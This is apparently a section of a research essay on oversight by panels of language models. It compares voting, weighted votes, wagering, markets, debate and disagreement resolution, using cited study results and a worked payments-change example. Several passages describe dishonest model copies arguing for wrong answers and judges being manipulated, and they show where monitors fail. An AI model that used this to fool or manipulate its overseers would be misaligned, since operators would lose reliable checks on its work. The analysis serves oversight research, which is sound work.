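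A panel with more correlated errors can still be more accurate. A majority vote of three independent forecasters, each right 67.9% of the time, would be right 76% of the time, below the 78.1% that one copy of the larger Tulu model achieves after preference training. An operator can also lower the correlation by making the answers more random. At a high sampling temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, Llama's error correlation fell to 0.21, but its accuracy fell to 61.9%. The effective number is therefore useful for comparing panels whose members are about equally accurate, but it is a bad target to optimise by itself.

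Mixing models helped more than adding copies. Across Llama, Qwen, Mistral and GLM models of similar size, errors had an average correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. Ten forecasters are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones at a correlation of 0.68 and about 2.2 at 0.40. At 0.40, adding more forecasters could never raise that number above 2.5. Giving ten copies of Llama different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, did nearly as well as mixing models, raising the effective number of independent forecasters from 1.6 to 2.1 with no loss of accuracy.

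TruthfulQA may exaggerate the problem, since models pick up the same popular misconceptions from the same texts. But stronger models may not solve it. The paper cites Kim and colleagues (2025), who surveyed more than 350 language models and found that correlated errors increase with capability.

### Weighting the votes

A majority vote gives every overseer the same weight, which is a mistake if some are more reliable than others. When errors are independent and there are two possible answers, a vote from an overseer that is right with probability *x* multiplies the odds by *x*/(1 − *x*). The best weight for its vote is therefore

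$$w=\ln\frac{x}{1-x}.$$

An overseer that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20 and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so the first outweighs five of the second combined.

Operators often don't know how accurate their overseers are, but they can estimate this from how often the overseers agree. If errors are independent and there are two answers, overseers with accuracies $x_1$ and $x_2$ agree on a share $a_{12}$ of questions, where

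$$(2x_1-1)(2x_2-1)=2a_{12}-1.$$

Suppose overseers A and B agree on 74% of questions, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. If each does better than chance, we can calculate from these rates that their accuracies are 90%, 80% and 70%, respectively, without checking any answers.

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, turn this idea into a practical method and test it on GPT-4o, Qwen2.5 14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4. The tasks were choosing the preferred of two chatbot answers (UltraFeedback), answering four-option exam questions (MMLU) and predicting which mothers would drop out of a telephone health programme (ARMMAN).

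| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 72.2% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| MMLU | 89.3% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| ARMMAN | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

The gains are small but consistent. Across 16 combinations of strong and weak models on the three tasks, the weighted vote beat the majority vote in 98% of cases.

Ai and colleagues also tried the "surprisingly popular" rule, which, in human crowds, picks the answer that turns out to be more common than people predicted. They derived the predictions from the models' past answers instead of asking the models for them. In a simulation with four independent voters and two possible answers, this rule was right 79.9% of the time, compared with 85.1% for a majority vote. The rule is meant to correct a bias that makes human crowds underrate the right answer, and Ai and colleagues argue that language models have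 less of this bias. A reversed version, which compares an answer's popularity with the popularity expected if the other voters had answered differently, was right 90.5% of the time. On the real tasks, the reversed version matched the weighted vote or did slightly worse.

Shared errors weaken all these methods. Two copies that always agree would look perfectly accurate under the agreement formula, even if they were always wrong together on hard questions. When Ai and colleagues used eight models, two from each of four families, weighting still raised accuracy on MMLU from 87.2% to 88.6%. They also found that on the MMLU questions where at least two of the four strong models chose the same wrong option, a majority vote was right 17% of the time and the weighted vote 25%, about the same as guessing.

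### Letting overseers set their own weights

A fixed weight doesn't suit a panel on which a different overseer has the important evidence each time. In a wagering mechanism, each overseer submits a forecast and a stake, and the stakes become the weights in an average. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, propose paying an overseer that stakes *w*

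$$w\,(s-b-cw),$$

where *s* is the score of its own forecast under a proper scoring rule, *b* is a benchmark computed from the other overseers' forecasts and stakes, and *c* is a positive constant. An overseer cannot change *b* by changing its own report, so it does best by stating its true belief, whatever it has staked.

If the overseer expects to beat the benchmark by *A*, its expected payment is *wA* − *cw*², which is highest at *w* = *A*/(2*c*). With *c* = 0.5, an overseer that expects to beat the benchmark by 0.2 stakes 0.2, and one that expects to do no better than the others stakes nothing. As with the LMSR, the operator's maximum loss doesn't grow with the number of overseers.

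In one experiment, four copies of Aloe, a medical version of Llama 3 8B, answered questions about biomedical research. For each question, one randomly chosen copy received the abstract of the relevant paper. Each copy had a small network that learned from past payments how much to stake.

| Forecast | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A copy without the abstract | 63.1% |
| Plain average of the four copies | 71.7% |
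| Average weighted by each copy's own certainty | 79.2% |
| Average weighted by stakes | 87.0% |
| A copy with the abstract | 87.6% |
| Weights learned centrally from all the copies' internal states | 87.8% |

Weighting by certainty can also make the combined forecast worse. In a synthetic forecasting task, evidence often moved the correct forecast closer to even odds, so the copy that had seen it gave a less certain forecast than the others. The certainty-weighted average was more than twice as far from the correct forecast as the plain average. The stakes always gave the most weight to the informed copy, and the resulting error was less than a tenth of the plain average's.

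The experiment with abstracts shows that stakes can identify an informed overseer, but not that they can combine several pieces of evidence, because the best strategy was to follow the copy with the abstract. With four different models and no private information, the stakes scored 81.2% on a medical exam, compared with 79.8% for the best single model and 76.5% for the plain average. On MMLU, the stakes scored 86.8%, below the best model's 87.2% but above the plain average's 85.2%.

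### Crowds of models against a human market

Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 language models, from Mistral 7B to Claude Opus 4.6, for probabilities on 254 yes-or-no questions from Manifold. Douven measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 0.5 scores 0.25.

On the 94 questions that resolved after every model's training data ended, the plain average of the forecasts scored 0.313, worse than always forecasting 0.5. A weighted formula that Douven fitted to earlier questions scored 0.241. Averaging needs calibrated forecasts, meaning that about 80% of the events given a probability of 0.8 happen. If all the models are overconfident in the same direction, their average is too.

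The fitted weights tended to be larger for models whose errors differed from the other models' errors, and were almost unrelated to each model's accuracy. Nine of the fifteen weights were negative, so a high forecast from one of those models lowered the combined forecast. An operator who keeps only the most accurate overseers could therefore discard useful ones.

Manifold's prices were much more accurate than the models. On the 208 questions compared, the models' average scored 0.266, while the market price in August 2025, when the most recent model's training data ended, scored 0.132. This gap is hard to interpret because about three quarters of the questions had resolved by then. For those questions, the market is scored on its closing price, and some models may have memorized the outcomes. The comparison is cleaner for September 2024, when only 27 questions had resolved. The market price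 then scored 0.204, and the three GPT models whose training data ended that month scored between 0.33 and 0.35.

Even so, the study doesn't show that markets beat averages. The market had human traders who could look things up and respond to each other, while Douven told the models to think briefly and not to search the web. Separating the effect of the mechanism from that of the participants would require the same models to trade on the same questions.

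### Market making and debate between models

*From Competition to Coordination*, published in November 2025, tests a version of Hubinger's market making, in which one model tries to shift another's prediction. The test uses two copies of the same model and no payments. One copy gives a probability, the other argues for changing it, and the first gives a new probability. They stop when the last three probabilities lie within 0.2 of each other, or after ten. The experiment covers 16 models from three families and five sets of questions on facts, common sense and ethics. The table gives the average change in accuracy from the first answer to the last, in percentage points.

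| Questions | GPT models | Qwen3 models | Llama 3 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | +2.7 | +6.1 | +5.0 |
| Scruples (everyday dilemmas) | +1.2 | +6.1 | +1.1 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | +1.0 | +6.7 | +0.9 |
| ETHICS, common sense | +1.8 | +6.1 | +0.7 |
| ETHICS, justice | −1.0 | +10.0 | −0.9 |

Medium-sized models gained the most. Qwen3 8B improved by 11 to 18 points on all five tasks, while the two open-weight GPT models got worse on four of them.

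The baseline is the model's first answer, so some of the gain could come from several more attempts. More attempts don't always help, though. When Llama 3.1 8B revised its own answers for three rounds in a separate test in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, its accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 76.4% to 67.2%. Whatever the source of the gain, both copies in the market-making experiment knew the same things, so the experiment is evidence about drawing out what one model knows, not about pooling what several know.

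Both papers also compare their mechanism with debate, and their results differ. *From Competition to Coordination* reports that market making was up to 8% more accurate than debate, although debate sometimes improved more on its starting point. The other paper placed ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, some of them instructed to push for the wrong answer, in either an LMSR market or a group debate. In the group debate, the copies argued with each other, without a separate judge.

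| Honest copies | Dishonest copies | Market accuracy | Debate accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 67.6% | 74.0% |
| 5 | 5 | 59.2% | 67.3% |
| 2 | 8 | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 9 | 59.6% | 44.0% |

Debate did better when at least half the copies were honest, and the market did better when most were dishonest. But the market was then right 60% of the time on questions with two answers, so it would be of little use to an operator who expected most of the panel to lie.

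None of the studies cited here compares a market with debate at equal compute, though the amount each uses can differ widely. Ten agents trading for three rounds take 30 turns on a single question, and in these markets they did no better than one agent answering once. A fair test would give each mechanism the same total number of tokens and include a single model working alone with that same total.

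### When debate helps the judge

Debate depends on a judge who can tell good arguments from bad ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested when a critic's arguments help a weaker judge decide whether a stronger model's answer is correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed answer. In the baseline, only the model that proposed the answer argued for it. In the debate, a critic could agree or disagree with the answer, and neither side had to defend a view it did not hold.

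| Task | Debaters | Judge | Change from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The changes are in points of macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers, so a judge cannot score well by accepting everything. Where the critic helped, the share of wrong answers the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected correct answers about as often as before.

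In the three successful pairings, but in neither of the other two, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, but an operator can test for both conditions beforehand. A single critique, with no further rounds of argument, provided nearly all of the benefit at a lower cost.

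People seem to gain more from debate than weaker models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about obscure scientific and technological developments. By design, about half the judges began with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while talking to a single adviser left it about the same. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

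Carro and colleagues also compared ways of combining several judges after a debate. With human judges, a vote weighted by confidence was right 65.3% of the time, compared with 45.8% before the debate, and discussion among the judges added nothing. With AI judges, diversity mattered more than the number of judges. A discussion among seven judges drawn at random from a pool of five models, with different personas, raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Among seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy went from 50.9% to 48.1%, which could be chance.

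The discussions among three copies also suggest why. A judge in the minority gave up a correct answer 25.8% of the time but a wrong answer only 17.7% of the time. In mixed panels, minority judges gave up correct answers 18.7% of the time and wrong ones 25.8% of the time. Debate relies on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which may not hold when the judges are copies that tend to follow the majority.

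### Asking the experts to settle their disagreement

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the contest with a joint search for the truth. Two expert models that disagree look for the crux, the point that causes their disagreement. In each round, an expert can keep its answer or adopt the other's. A weaker model then reads the conversation and decides.

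The test used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of the two experts was initially right. One pair of experts was GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the other was GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 4B.

| Method | First pair | Second pair | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed positions | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
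| Two separate expert opinions | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Always following the better expert | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

The new method clearly beat debate, but for the first pair it was worse than showing the judge two separate opinions. On average, it was also slightly worse than always following the better expert, which requires only a track record. A judge working alone could score below 50% because the questions had more than two options.

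The judge contributed very little, because the experts reached agreement in at least 96% of cases and the judge then accepted their answer almost every time. The method therefore provides no further check when both experts settle on the wrong answer, as they often did. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the experts are honest, and they leave out every question on which both experts started with the same wrong answer, which is where shared errors do most harm.

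### Scoring a mechanism by whether honesty pays

Most of these studies measure how often the final verdict is right. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that this is the wrong measure for oversight, because a judge who believes everything looks accurate as long as the models happen to be honest. Their benchmark instead uses the agent score difference,

$$\ln p_{\text{true}}-\ln p_{\text{false}},$$

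where the first probability is how strongly the judge believes an agent that argues for the right answer, and the second is how strongly it believes an agent that argues for the wrong one. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is 0.29. For a judge who believes everything, both are 1 and the difference is zero, so an agent gains nothing by being honest.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues ran a small demonstration with 100 school mathematics problems and GPT-4o mini as the judge. Debate had the highest score of the protocols they tested. Letting the judge question a single adviser did worse than giving the judge no help, apparently because the conversation made the judge easier to manipulate. They list market making among the proposed protocols but did not test it.

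The measure would need a small change for a panel with divided evidence, because it assumes that an honest agent argues for the right answer. In the payments case, the gateway overseer reports honestly but moves the price the wrong way and loses 0.98. An operator could instead compare an overseer's earnings over many cases when it reports its evidence truthfully with its earnings when it misreports.

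### The payments case under each mechanism

In the payments case, the code overseer estimates 0.8, the gateway overseer 0.2 and the log overseer 0.45, while all the evidence together supports 0.85.

| Mechanism | Verdict on the change | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Safe, by two votes to one | Overseers that are usually right alone and make independent errors |
| Plain average | 0.48 | Calibrated forecasts |
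| Average weighted by stakes | Between 0.2 and 0.8 | An overseer whose own forecast is nearly right, and settled cases to learn from |
| Debate | Unsafe, if a debater has read the logs | A judge who can follow and check the argument |
| Market | 0.85, if the log overseer can explain the earlier prices | Settlement, and traders who can infer from prices |

Changing the weights on the votes would not solve the problem. The log overseer would vote "safe" whether or not it had found a side route, so the three votes are the same for this dangerous change as for a harmless one that the gateway fully covers. Any weights that block the dangerous change also block the harmless one.

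The stakes have a similar problem. If the gateway and log overseers stake nothing, the verdict is the code overseer's 0.8, which happens to be close to the right answer. But the code overseer would also have forecast 0.8 if there were no side route. Another overseer has the evidence that distinguishes the two cases, but it has no reason to think its own forecast is especially good.

In a debate, a critic that has read all three sources needs only one statement. It can point to the requests that bypass the gateway, and the judge can then look for them in the logs.

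If the code and gateway overseers tried to resolve their disagreement without the log overseer, they would probably agree that the change is safe. They could still help by stating the crux, which is whether every request passes through the gateway. The operator could then ask the log overseer.

In the market, a log overseer that cannot infer what led to the earlier prices may just move the price from 0.3 to its own estimate of 0.45. An operator who merges every change priced below 0.5 would then merge this one. Galanis's experiments suggest that language models often fail at this kind of inference.

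None of the mechanisms helps if all three overseers assume that nothing bypasses a gateway. The log overseer would then dismiss the stray requests as a logging error, the market would probably stop near 0.3, and no overseer would raise the side route in a debate. A second copy of the log overseer would probably make the same mistake, so the operator would do better to give the logs to a different model.
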